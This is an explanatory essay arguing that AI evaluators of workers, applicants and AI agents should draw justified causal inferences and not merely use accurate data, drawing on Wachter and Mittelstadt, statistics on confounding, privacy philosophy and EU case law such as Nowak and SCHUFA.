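# Requiring AI evaluators to draw reasonable inferences, not only to use accurate data

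## How an accurate record can lead to a wrong judgement

An AI system that judges people can reach a wrong conclusion about someone even when its records contain no errors. Suppose a supervisor in a company's complaints department gives a trusted worker the complaints that nobody else has managed to settle. The worker closes fewer cases than her colleagues, takes longer over each one, and gets lower marks from customers, most of whom were angry before they reached her. The company's rating software has accurate data on all of this. It ranks her near the bottom of the department, and her manager takes the ranking to mean that she does not work hard enough.

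If she asks to see her file, she will find nothing in it to correct. The manager made the mistake afterwards, by attributing to her character results that came mostly from how the supervisor shared out the cases. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) addresses the general problem, quoting a 2013 argument by Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky that with large collections of data, the accuracy of the conclusions often needs scrutiny, rather than that of the raw data.

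### Which systems count as evaluators

An evaluator is an AI system used to judge a person or another AI agent, called the subject. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by running code, searching the web or operating other software. AI systems that produce credit scores or score job applicants to rank them are evaluators, and so are language models used to screen résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) defines the validity of a résumé screen as how closely the model's assessment matches the candidate's skills and fitness for the role.

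Ratings of people already in work are widespread, though the extent varies by country. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate the tasks of human managers. Evaluation tools, one category of this software, set targets for workers, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or keep a leaderboard. About 90% of the American managers had such tools at their firms, compared with an average of 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. These figures overstate how common AI evaluators are because, as the OECD notes, not all of these tools use AI.

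Other evaluators are language models that judge the work of machines. The model reads an answer, a summary or the log of an agent's actions, together with a set of criteria, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter machine-written training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a judge marks an agent down for a failure that a broken tool caused, training on that mark may therefore discourage sound behaviour.

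Agents are also hard to judge from their logs alone. A log may show that an agent edited a file and announced success, but not the state of the file itself, or of a database or web page that the agent used. You et al. describe a newer kind of judge that rereads files, queries the database or reruns the code before giving a verdict. Some systems also identify the agent or step responsible for a failure. These systems are evaluators too, and their task is close to that of the manager in the complaints department.

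### From record to treatment

The company takes three steps to get from the complaints worker's file to a formal warning. It moves from record to claim when it treats her closed cases as evidence of something more, for example that she is a weak performer or that she will close few cases next quarter. It moves from claim to explanation when someone gives a reason, such as a lack of diligence. It moves from explanation to treatment when it issues the warning. A company can get any of these steps right and the next one wrong.

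*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) breaks down a hiring decision in much the same way. A model forecasts how long each applicant would stay in a job. The employer applies the forecast to one applicant, interprets a low figure as poor diligence and rejects the application. The forecast may be accurate, but it does not measure diligence, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are open to them. Even a sound finding about diligence would not establish that rejection was the right response.

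A signal is a recorded fact that the evaluator uses, such as a borrower's missed March payment. An inference is a claim about the subject that goes beyond what the record states, such as that this borrower is unreliable. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory group of European data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, similarly separated data that people provide or a company observes from data that the company derives or infers. It classed credit scores as inferred data. Its examples of subjective assessments, which Wachter and Mittelstadt treat as a type of inference, include "Titius is a good worker and merits promotion". That sentence contains a claim about Titius and a recommendation for how to treat him, and evidence for the claim does not automatically support the recommendation.

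A claim based on an accurate record still needs to be justified. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, points out that a standardised score cannot by itself establish that an applicant's answer is adequate evidence of the skill being assessed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem with how hiring algorithms are tested. Because success in a job is hard to measure, developers often check an algorithm against past hiring decisions. The algorithm may have learned to predict what earlier recruiters did, for good reasons or bad, and checking it against those same decisions can fail to reveal this.

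A causal attribution is an inference about what or who caused an outcome, such as "the project was late because the new engineer was careless". One common reason attributions go wrong is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. For instance, graduates of prestigious universities may get better ratings at work because a privileged background helped them get both into the university and into more favourable assignments. In the complaints department, the confounder is the difficulty of the cases, which affects both who receives a case and whether anyone can settle it.

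The other is selection, where outcomes are recorded only for some subjects. For example, an employer sees the job performance of the people it hired but never that of the people it turned away. Every entry in its data can be correct, yet the employer can't compare the two groups. A model that performs well on past employees may do badly on the kind of applicant the employer has always rejected, and the employer can't check this with its own data.

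### Predicting an outcome and explaining it

Many decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with another who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first has to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only a reliable sign that rain is likely. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose a disease from a symptom, even though the symptom is an effect of the disease.

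The umbrella problem also arises in the complaints department. If the supervisor keeps sending the hardest cases to the same worker, her past results will predict her future results well, and a manager can safely use them to forecast how many complaints the department will close next quarter. The forecast works because the confounder, the way cases are assigned, stays the same. It would fail if the supervisor began to share the cases out evenly, and the manager can't use it to judge how hard she works or how good she is. Mukundan and colleagues stress that the interpretation is wrong even before the forecast fails. A manager who calls her lazy is therefore already mistaken while the forecast is still accurate.

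Statisticians build different models for the two purposes. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes an explanatory model as one that stands for a causal relationship; its builder derives it from a theory and uses data to test hypotheses that already exist. A predictive model captures an association, often comes straight from the data, and has to do well on new cases. Part of the difference shows up in the standard breakdown of a forecast's expected squared error:

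expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

Prediction error comes from the variance of the outcome, which is noise that would remain even with a perfect model; from bias, which results from specifying the model wrongly; and from estimation variance, which results from having only a sample to learn from. Someone who wants an explanation tries above all to remove bias, while a forecaster tries to minimize the combined error from bias and estimation variance, even if that means accepting a somewhat false model. For example, leaving out a weak cause adds a little bias but leaves fewer quantities to estimate. With few or noisy records, this can reduce the total error, so a "wrong" model can predict better than the correct one, as Shmueli shows.

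If the same worker always gets the hard cases, adding a measure of case difficulty may barely improve the forecasts of a model that already has her past results. An engineer who looks only at forecast error could reasonably drop that measure to keep the model simple, but that would remove the one variable that explains her results.

More records of the same kind will not fix this problem. Mukundan and colleagues explain why, using *o* for everything the evaluator can observe and *z* for a hidden attribute such as diligence. The records can show *p(o)*, the frequency of each pattern of observations, but not *q(z | o)*, the probability of each level of diligence given a pattern. Without some further restriction, every choice of *q* yields a joint distribution *p(o)q(z | o)* that fits the records equally well. A model in which the worker is lazy and her cases are ordinary can therefore match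 one in which she is diligent and her cases are hard on every recorded figure. Similarly, a count of reported infections could come from a small outbreak that doctors mostly detected or a large one that they mostly missed.

Choosing between explanations requires a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. The company might measure the difficulty of each complaint, or assign complaints at random for a while. A well-supported restriction on *q* can also settle some questions while leaving others open. But a high accuracy score cannot prove why a subject's results turned out as they did, however large the data set behind it.

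### When the judgement leads to action

Scores mostly affect people through the decisions that follow them. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) describes a decision's effects by giving each person a potential outcome for each action the decision-maker could take. The complaints worker has one potential outcome if the company dismisses her, another if it sends her on a training course, and a third if it gives her easier cases. A forecast of her results under present arrangements does not show which action would work best. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates systems that predict risk from systems that target an intervention at the people it is likely to help. Two workers can have the same low forecast, one because she lacks training and the other because of her caseload, and the training course would help only the first.

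The action can also distort later evidence. The paper *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that models that forecast medical outcomes can do harm once treatment decisions depend on them, and it recommends that hospitals monitor what happens to patients as well as how accurate the predictions are. The same can happen in an office. If the complaints worker loses her bonus and her access to training because of a low rating, her results may well get worse, and the next review will seem to confirm the rating.

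Outsiders often cannot see how people use a system's score when they make the final decision. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines recommendations from pymetrics, a hiring-assessment system, but acknowledges having no information on how hiring managers used them in their final decisions. In such cases, testing the score only partly tests how applicants were treated.

### Rights, duties and technical standards

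A rule against bad inferences can be a legal right, a legal duty or a technical standard. A legal right depends on the person being judged to know about it and use it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. That right does little for the complaints worker, whose data are accurate. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about a job applicant who accepts that an employer's record of her work history is correct but disputes that it shows poor integrity. Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would cover the conclusion itself.

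A legal duty falls on the institution, whether or not any subject complains. The EU's AI Act imposes duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including one on assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A duty of reasonable inference would require the institution to be able to justify the claims it infers from data, as well as keep the data accurate. The company would have to show why the worker's closed cases support the claim that she is not diligent, rather than leave her to prove that she is. It would also need to settle who is accountable for the claim, which firms seem unsure about. In the OECD survey, the problem managers reported most often was unclear accountability for a wrong decision, mentioned by 28% of those using the tools.

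A technical standard specifies what the system must do, in terms that an engineer can test. It might require the rating software to compare workers only with colleagues who handled similar cases. Where the software has no information on how difficult the cases were, the standard might require it to abstain, meaning to report that the evidence does not settle the cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook on AI risk that could inform such a standard. In it, NIST advises developers to look for confounding and discusses stand-in measures for qualities such as honesty, but nobody has to follow the playbook unless a law or contract requires it.

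Satisfying one kind of rule need not satisfy another. Rating software can pass every technical test its maker set, and an employer can still breach a duty by using the score for a purpose the tests never covered. An employer can also have a sound justification on file that the worker has no right to read. The gap between kinds of rule is wider for AI agents because the GDPR protects only information about natural persons, so an agent that an AI judge wrongly blames for a failure has no claim under it. The agent's protection depends on the standard to which engineers built the judge and on any duties the operator has taken on.

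## The case for a duty of reasonable inference, and the case against

In their proposal for European data protection law, Wachter and Mittelstadt start from the limits of explaining decisions. A bank can tell a rejected loan applicant which records it used, such as her income, postcode and banking history, but she still won't know whether they justify the conclusion that she is an unreliable borrower. Nobody can verify or refute a claim about her future conduct at the time of the decision, and the explanation arrives only after the bank has acted. Wachter and Mittelstadt add that people who cannot predict what companies will conclude from their behaviour lose some control over how others see them, and may start to censor themselves.

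### A right to reasonable inferences

The proposed right would cover only "high-risk" inferences, which Wachter and Mittelstadt define by two conditions. The first is that the inference invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. The second is that it has low verifiability, meaning it is a prediction or an opinion, and is used for an important decision. The article is inconsistent about whether an inference must meet both conditions. One passage requires both, but a later one accepts either, because requiring both might set the threshold too high, and leaves the question open for debate.

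"Important" means that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a phrase from the GDPR. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only when no human takes part. Wachter and Mittelstadt drop that restriction, since the danger of a strange inference doesn't depend on how much of the decision a machine makes. The right they propose would cover the complaints department, where software ranks the workers and a manager issues the warning.

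Before using high-risk inferences at scale, the controller (the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) would have to justify three things:

- The data are an acceptable basis for the inference. This is partly a moral question. Mouse movements and browsing behaviour are invasive sources, and a postcode can act as a proxy for a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity.
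- The inference is relevant to the purpose or decision, and acceptable for it. A lender would have to say why an applicant's Facebook friends bear on a loan.
- The data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The words "at scale" leave controllers free to experiment, since they could hardly show that a method works without trying it. But Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want controllers to decide alone whether an inference does more harm than good. They also apply the right to inferences a controller buys from someone else, so an employer could not escape it by using another firm's scores.

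The person could contest an inference after the controller has drawn it. Some inferences are easy to check. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns her home, she can send proof and expect a correction, because both sides want accurate data. But nobody can verify today whether Jade will default on a loan in the next five years. Jade could still object that the source data are irrelevant or incomplete, and supply more data.

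The controller would not have to change its evaluation. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to preserve private organisations' freedom to evaluate people, so contesting gives Jade, the complaints worker, a hearing and a chance to persuade the company. She could point out that her rating ignores the difficulty of her cases, and the company could listen and still keep the rating. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the justification the company gives in advance.

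Section 28b of Germany's data protection law, which dates from 2010 and is no longer in force, was a rule of this kind for credit scoring. In Wachter and Mittelstadt's translation, it required predictions about people to use a method that was sound by the current standards of science, mathematics or statistics, and legally obtained data that was relevant to the type of prediction. The scorer could not base a prediction solely on someone's address, and if it used the address at all, it had to tell the person and keep a record of having told them. The section is evidence that a legislature can write requirements for inferences into law, though its existence alone does not show that it protected borrowers.

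### Reliable statistics and mistaken causes

The complaints worker's rating could satisfy all three requirements. Her employer is entitled to keep records of her closed cases, and those records are relevant to a performance review and predict her results well. The manager would still be wrong to conclude that she lacks diligence.

The three requirements do not oblige a controller to rule out other causes, though a generous reader might interpret the relevance requirement more strictly. Wachter and Mittelstadt quote a warning from the Article 29 Working Party against "any over-reliance on correlations", and someone could argue that closed cases are relevant to diligence only after an adjustment for difficulty. But as evidence of reliability, Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest statistical verification, which can succeed even when the causal explanation is wrong.

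Mukundan and colleagues show how with a standard calculation. Suppose that a student's performance at university, *Y*, depends on her score in an admissions test, *X₁*, and on the quality of her school, *X₂*:

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

Here α is a constant and ε stands for everything else, which averages zero at every combination of score and school. An analyst who leaves school quality out of the model will estimate a different slope for the test score, *b₁*, even with unlimited data:

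b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much scores and school quality rise together, and the variance, Var, measures how spread out the scores are. In an invented example, one more point on the test goes with 0.5 more points at university among students from equally good schools, so β₁ is 0.5. If β₂ is 2 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.2, the analyst's slope is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9.

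She could estimate that 0.9 very precisely and use it to forecast the marks of similar students, but nearly half of it reflects their schools. An admissions office that took a low score as a sign of limited capacity to learn would be judging a student's ability by their poor schooling. If it then refused the student a place, it would also deny them the chance to develop that ability.

Unlike a reliability test, a causal requirement would make the institution state what it thinks caused the result, identify the plausible alternatives, and produce evidence or a defensible assumption against them. The company would have to compare the complaints worker with colleagues who handled similar complaints before calling her lazy.

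### An argument from the Indian constitution

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right, while Mukundan and colleagues try to derive a similar burden from the existing right to privacy. In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court of India unanimously recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it to dignity and autonomy.

The derivation begins with an observation by Justice Chandrachud, one of the judges, that information can be recombined. The output of one process becomes the input of another, and together they reveal more about people than those people knowingly disclosed. Mukundan and colleagues reason that if privacy exists to protect autonomy, protection should extend beyond the original record to the conclusions an institution draws from it, because someone can lose a job over such a conclusion without any new disclosure of confidential data.

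They then turn to the judgment's tests for State interference with privacy, which must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Institutions often defend a measure by citing a claim about a person, in which case the link between the measure and its aim depends on that claim. An employer may legitimately want honest staff, for example, but that aim is not evidence that a low score indicates dishonesty. So when a court weighs a measure's benefits against its harms, it should count a benefit that depends on an inference only as far as the evidence supports the inference. It can still count a benefit that has been demonstrated independently, such as an improvement in an observable outcome, because that benefit doesn't depend on whether the model was right about anyone's character.

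On this account, the institution carries the burden of proof because the person may be unable to disprove a claim about a hidden trait. Mukundan and colleagues also go further than Wachter and Mittelstadt on remedies. They want a reviewer with the power to disregard an unsupported output and correct the decision that followed, and they set out the evidence this reviewer would need in a document they call a Validity Case.

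However, the argument that privacy extends to the quality of inferences comes from Mukundan and colleagues, not from the court. It is also stronger against governments than against companies, because the tests of legality and proportionality apply to the State. For private employers, they rely on the court's recognition that private actors also threaten privacy and that the State has a positive obligation to protect people. The duty would reach these employers through sectoral regulation, data protection duties or conditions in public contracts. For workers in private companies, the argument is therefore mainly a reason for lawmakers to create the duty.

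### Whether an inference can wrong the person it concerns

Both proposals appeal to privacy, but philosophers disagree about whether drawing an inference can violate it. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) discusses Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Radar scanned the public Twitter posts of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without informing the people who had written the posts. Samaritans maintained that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after launching it.

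Rumbold and Wilson hold that people can waive a right only intentionally. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA sequence online to promote medical research. A researcher works out from it that she has a rare genetic disorder, which she has kept secret, and tells the newspapers. Annabel never meant to publish the diagnosis, so on their view the researcher violates her right to privacy. They accept the surprising consequence that Sherlock Holmes would infringe her right by deducing her condition from stories she told him at a party, even if he told nobody.

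In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the opposite view. His "Inference Principle" holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing. Each step was innocent, so it is hard to see where a violation could have occurred. Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of justice, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. He also points out an odd result of Rumbold and Wilson's view. If a man knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and has a neighbour who wants to keep his own politics private, the man would have some obligation to avoid learning what the neighbour drives.

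This disagreement concerns true conclusions about private facts, which is not the complaints worker's problem. Annabel really has the disorder, and Mainz stipulates that the inferences in his examples are correct. He remarks that it would be strange if a false belief about someone violated her privacy. By "legitimate" he means morally legitimate, and he sets aside whether the evidence is good. A person could therefore accept the Inference Principle and still think the company owes the worker a justification before it warns her.

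*The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, which argues that no such right exists, suggests what that obligation could apply to. It holds that acquiring information is not an action, because it only puts someone in a new internal state. The means of acquiring information and the uses of it are actions that people can control, so rights can govern them. On this view, the worker would have no right that her manager not come to believe she is lazy, but she could have a right that he not discipline her because of that belief. An organisation also chooses to run an evaluator, so a rule could govern that too.

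Other philosophers start from what it takes to treat someone as an individual. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), argues that this requires giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and not disparaging her capacity to choose for herself. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl, in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate those duties. These accounts fit the case of the complaints worker better than privacy does. The company wrongs her by not looking at the evidence it has of how she handled each complaint, even if she turns out to be lazy.

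An institution can treat people as individuals and still use statistics. Mukundan and colleagues accept that evidence about a population can support a forecast about one member of it. The institution must show that its comparison group is suitable, and it must let the person present facts missing from the records, such as a career break that makes an applicant's work history look worse than it is.

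### Subjectivity, secrecy and free speech

In 2020 Canada's privacy commissioner consulted on how to adapt the country's privacy law to AI. Responding for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) argued in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* that a right to reasonable inferences would not solve the problem. They argued that people would struggle to identify what is reasonable because the test seems subjective. They also argued that companies need to be able to draw inferences that others find unreasonable, as long as they do not infringe people's rights or commit an abuse such as breaching consumer protection law. If research showed that behaviour on social networks improved credit scores, a bank should be free to use it even if some of the inferences seemed wrong to the customer, subject to concerns about consent and about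 proxies for protected traits. They proposed instead a right to negotiate with a human after an AI system has made a decision.

The word "reasonable" is vague, but Wachter and Mittelstadt's three requirements make it more specific, as did section 28b when it referred to the state of the art in statistics. Part of what counts as reasonable still depends on values. No statistical test can settle whether a lender may judge people by their friends, and Wachter and Mittelstadt call for debate sector by sector. The causal part is less subjective, because it is a question of fact whether the company compared the worker with colleagues who had similar cases.

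A right to negotiate has the same problem that Wachter and Mittelstadt identify in the GDPR's right to contest decisions. A challenge succeeds only if the decision-maker has broken some standard, so where no standard exists, no challenge can succeed. A worker could negotiate at length with a manager who isn't required to have good evidence. Snyder Caron and Gupta concede that people can be prejudiced and inflexible, and that a human reviewer may become a token who defers to the machine.

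Companies may also object that a justification would expose their trade secrets. European law protects information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to a holder who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this definition is broad enough to include inferences about customers, and they expect it to be a substantial barrier. But a company rarely has to publish its formula to support a claim. It can tell the worker whether the rating adjusts for difficult cases, and show the rest to a regulator. The weakness is that she then depends on the regulator to examine evidence she cannot see.

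The freedom to conduct a business also raises the question of how much work the duty would impose. Snyder Caron and Gupta note that a very small firm lacks the reserves that a multinational bank can spend on compliance. This is a reason to require more evidence only when the stakes are higher. Mukundan and colleagues would make review stricter as the consequences become more severe and the claim becomes harder to support.

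Free speech is a harder case, and Wachter and Mittelstadt do little more than list it among the interests to be balanced. A rating can be an opinion, and a law requiring people to prove their opinions before voicing them would be intolerable. The duty avoids most of this conflict if it applies only when an opinion is used to make a decision. The manager could still think and say that the worker is lazy, but the company would need support for that opinion before cutting her bonus because of it.

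The conflict is sharper under Wachter and Mittelstadt's condition on privacy and reputation. If that condition is enough by itself, the right would cover a damaging inference even if no one based a decision on it. A firm that sells ratings is between a speaker and a decision-maker. The law could place the duty on the buyer who acts on the rating, but the buyer would need evidence that only the seller has.

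### Prediction, human judges and personal data

A confounded signal can still predict well, as the worker's past results do, so a general duty to get causes right would forbid many useful forecasts. Mukundan and colleagues accept this and hold that only causal explanations and interventions need causal evidence. The objection therefore succeeds against a duty to give a causal account of every score.

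An accurate forecast does not justify a manager in calling a worker lazy, because that claim goes beyond the forecast. Nor does it justify an employer in rejecting every applicant with a low retention forecast, because the employer is also claiming that this policy improves recruitment, which the forecast's accuracy does not establish.

Defenders of AI evaluators can also point out that human judges make the same mistake. A manager without software would see the same low figures and might well draw the same conclusion. Mukundan and colleagues reply that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny, so an employer that replaces a score with interviews has to validate the interviews. If they are right, the comparison is a reason to hold people to the duty too.

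The comparison does matter when an institution decides whether to stop using an evaluator. Mukundan and colleagues would weigh a proposed system against existing practice and other workable options. If the alternative is a manager with even poorer judgment, a ban could leave the workers worse off. But the company can keep the forecast and remove the remark about character.

The duty could also increase surveillance. To find out why a worker's results fell, an evaluator might need to know about her health, her family or her private messages, and an employer could use the duty as an excuse to collect that information. Mukundan and colleagues insist that missing information should limit what an institution claims, and that the institution needs a separate justification for gathering more. Extra data may not help, since adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce bias.

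Much of the missing context concerns the institution. The company can record who assigned each complaint, how difficult it was and whether the software was working that day, all without learning about the worker's home life. If the explanation is private, she can choose whether to offer it, and the evaluator can abstain if she doesn't. But a worker who would rather not disclose an illness still has a worse choice than her healthy colleagues.

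### A narrower duty

The objection about prediction is a good reason to limit the causal part of the duty. That part could apply only where the evaluator states or implies why something happened, or where the subject is treated as responsible for it. For other consequential uses, the institution would still have to show that its data are acceptable, relevant and reliable, but it would not have to explain causes.

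Evaluators can imply a cause without stating one. A screen that shows "low diligence" beside a falling number of closed cases gives the manager an explanation for the fall, however the technical manual describes the score. Mukundan and colleagues count claims conveyed by interfaces and decision practices, as well as those in the documentation. A sensible test of what an evaluator claims is therefore what its users take the output to mean.

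When the duty applies can't depend on wording alone, because the company could then avoid the duty by deleting "diligence" from the screen while still issuing warnings. A warning for poor work makes sense only if the worker could have done better, whereas planning next quarter's staffing doesn't depend on that. The table applies this distinction to the complaints worker and to an applicant whom an employer expects to leave early.

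| Use of the score | Claim behind it | What the institution would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning next quarter's staffing | The worker will close few cases under present arrangements | Accurate forecasts, and no planned change to those arrangements |
| Offering the worker training | Training would improve her results | The effect of the training on similar workers |
| Warning the worker | Her own conduct caused the low results | Evidence against other causes, such as harder cases |
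| Rejecting the applicant | She will probably leave early, and rejecting such people improves recruitment | Accuracy for applicants as well as past employees, and evidence on the effect of the policy |
| Telling the applicant that she lacks diligence | The forecast reflects her character | A sound measure of diligence, and evidence against other causes |

The fourth row shows what the narrower duty leaves out. Rejection can do as much harm as a warning, yet an employer that says only "we expect you to leave" makes no claim about fault. Likewise, a university could reject the student from the poor school based on an accurate forecast without owing her an explanation of what caused the predicted result. These people must rely on the other requirements, especially the one on acceptable data, and on discrimination law for protection.

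Some treatments are also hard to classify. A lender that charges a higher rate may say it is only pricing a risk, while the borrower experiences the rate as a penalty for being irresponsible. Even so, the narrower duty is easier to defend than a general one. It requires causal evidence only from institutions that rely on a causal claim, and an institution that cannot produce the evidence can make a weaker claim instead.

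An assessor could sometimes meet the duty without a complete explanation. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when several explanations remain credible, the assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. Suppose the company can't tell whether the worker lacks diligence or has harder cases. A warning would be justified only if she lacks diligence, but giving her an ordinary mix of complaints for a month is sensible either way and would help to show which explanation is right.

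### When the subject is an AI agent

Arguments from privacy and dignity concern human beings, and whether an AI agent could have interests of its own is a separate question. The case for the duty doesn't depend on the answer, because wrong verdicts about agents harm people. Suppose a coding agent fails a task because a test server was down, and an AI judge blames the agent's reasoning. The operator may pay to replace a good agent and leave the server broken. A developer who trains the agent on the verdict may make it worse for later users.

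The duty therefore protects those who rely on the verdict or are affected by it. They could secure it through a contract or a technical standard, since data protection law gives the agent no claim. Sometimes the inference is also about a person, as when a company blames the employee who set up the failed agent. She should have the same protection as any other worker.

The narrower version of the duty can be applied to AI evaluators with little change. A leaderboard that reports how often each agent succeeds under identical conditions needs reliable measurements, but it does not explain why a particular run failed. The causal requirement would apply once a judge names the agent as the cause of a failure, or someone retrains or replaces the agent on that assumption. The agent's operator or developer would have to bring any challenge.

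Two of the practical difficulties are smaller for agents. An agent has no private life to intrude on, although its logs may contain personal data about its users. Engineers can also often run an executed counterfactual, in which they restart the agent from a saved point with one thing changed and see whether the outcome changes. In the example, the operator could restore the server and rerun the agent from just before the failure to see whether it completes the task. A manager cannot rerun a worker's last quarter in this way, so it is fair to expect stronger causal evidence from evaluators of agents.

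## What current law requires of an inference

Lawmakers wrote most data protection and credit reporting rules to keep records accurate. Courts have since had to decide how far those rules extend to the conclusions institutions draw from the records. The complaints worker's file contains no errors, so these laws help her only if they cover the software's rating of her or her manager's belief that she lacks diligence.

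Many laws now let people see an inference about themselves or learn the reasons for a decision that relied on it. Far fewer require the institution to have good evidence for it, and none of the laws below expressly requires the institution to rule out other causes.

### Seeing and correcting an assessment in the EU

The GDPR's rules on accuracy and correction cover an assessment only if it is personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled twice on whether an assessment qualifies, both times under the directive that came before the GDPR.

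*YS and M and S* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. For each application, an immigration officer wrote an internal document, called a minute, that recorded the applicant's details and analysed how the law applied to them. The applicants asked to see their minutes, and the minister refused. The Court held that the facts about each applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that an applicant could check whether the facts were right, whereas access to the analysis would serve government transparency rather than privacy.

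After the ruling, the applicants could get a full summary of the facts in the minute and have a wrong date or nationality corrected. They could not use data protection law to obtain the officer's reasoning. Anyone who disagreed with that reasoning had to challenge the permit decision itself under administrative law.

The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam and asked for his script. The accountancy institute that ran it refused, saying the script was not personal data. The Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that this can include opinions and assessments. Nowak's answers showed what he knew, and the examiner's comments were an opinion of his performance that could affect his career, so both were his personal data.

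But the Court held that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. An examination script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, so he cannot have a wrong answer corrected. Nowak could complain if the institute had mixed up his script with someone else's or lost part of it, or if the written comments did not match the examiner's actual conclusions. He could not use the right to correction to argue that those conclusions were wrong.

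The complaints worker is in much the same position. Her rating is information about her, so she can ask to see it. She can have it corrected if the software credited her with another worker's figures or displayed a different rank from the one it calculated. But if the software calculated the rank as its designers intended, the rating is an accurate record of a poor evaluation. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the two cases as largely limiting data protection law to the inputs of a decision.

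Guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party adopted in 2018 give her slightly more help. They describe a doctor's surgery whose software places a man in a group at high risk of heart disease. Because the classification states only a probability, it is not necessarily inaccurate if he never becomes ill, but he can still add a statement to the record. The complaints worker could likewise ask for a note on the difficulty of her cases, under the GDPR's right to have incomplete data completed. A later manager might read the note and discount the rating, but the company would not have to change it.

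### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR allows an organisation to make a significant decision about a person with no human involvement only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

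Credit agencies could argue that this rule did not apply to them, because they only produce scores and lenders decide how to use them. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made that argument after it gave a lender negative information about a loan applicant and the lender turned the applicant down. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data the applicant believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

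In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave applicants without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one if it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one without knowing how the score worked.

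After the ruling, an applicant could treat the score as the decision and demand the safeguards of Article 22 from the agency that produced it. Relying on the GDPR's preamble, the Court added that these safeguards include using appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and keeping the risk of error low. These requirements are the closest its rulings on scoring have come to a rule about how to draw an inference. They would exclude a score that predicts badly, but could allow one that predicts well because of a confounder, for the same reason that Wachter and Mittelstadt's test of statistical reliability could.

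The case also cast doubt on national rules like Germany's old section 28b. Section 31 of the data protection law that took effect in 2018 replaced it and also required credit scores to use a scientifically recognised statistical method. The referring court doubted that the GDPR allowed Germany to have such a rule, and the Court of Justice left that question to the referring court.

*SCHUFA* could help the complaints worker if her manager signs whatever warnings the ranking suggests, since she could argue that the ranking is the real decision. If he looks at her cases and thinks about them before deciding, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even if he reaches the same wrong conclusion.

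### What a company has to explain

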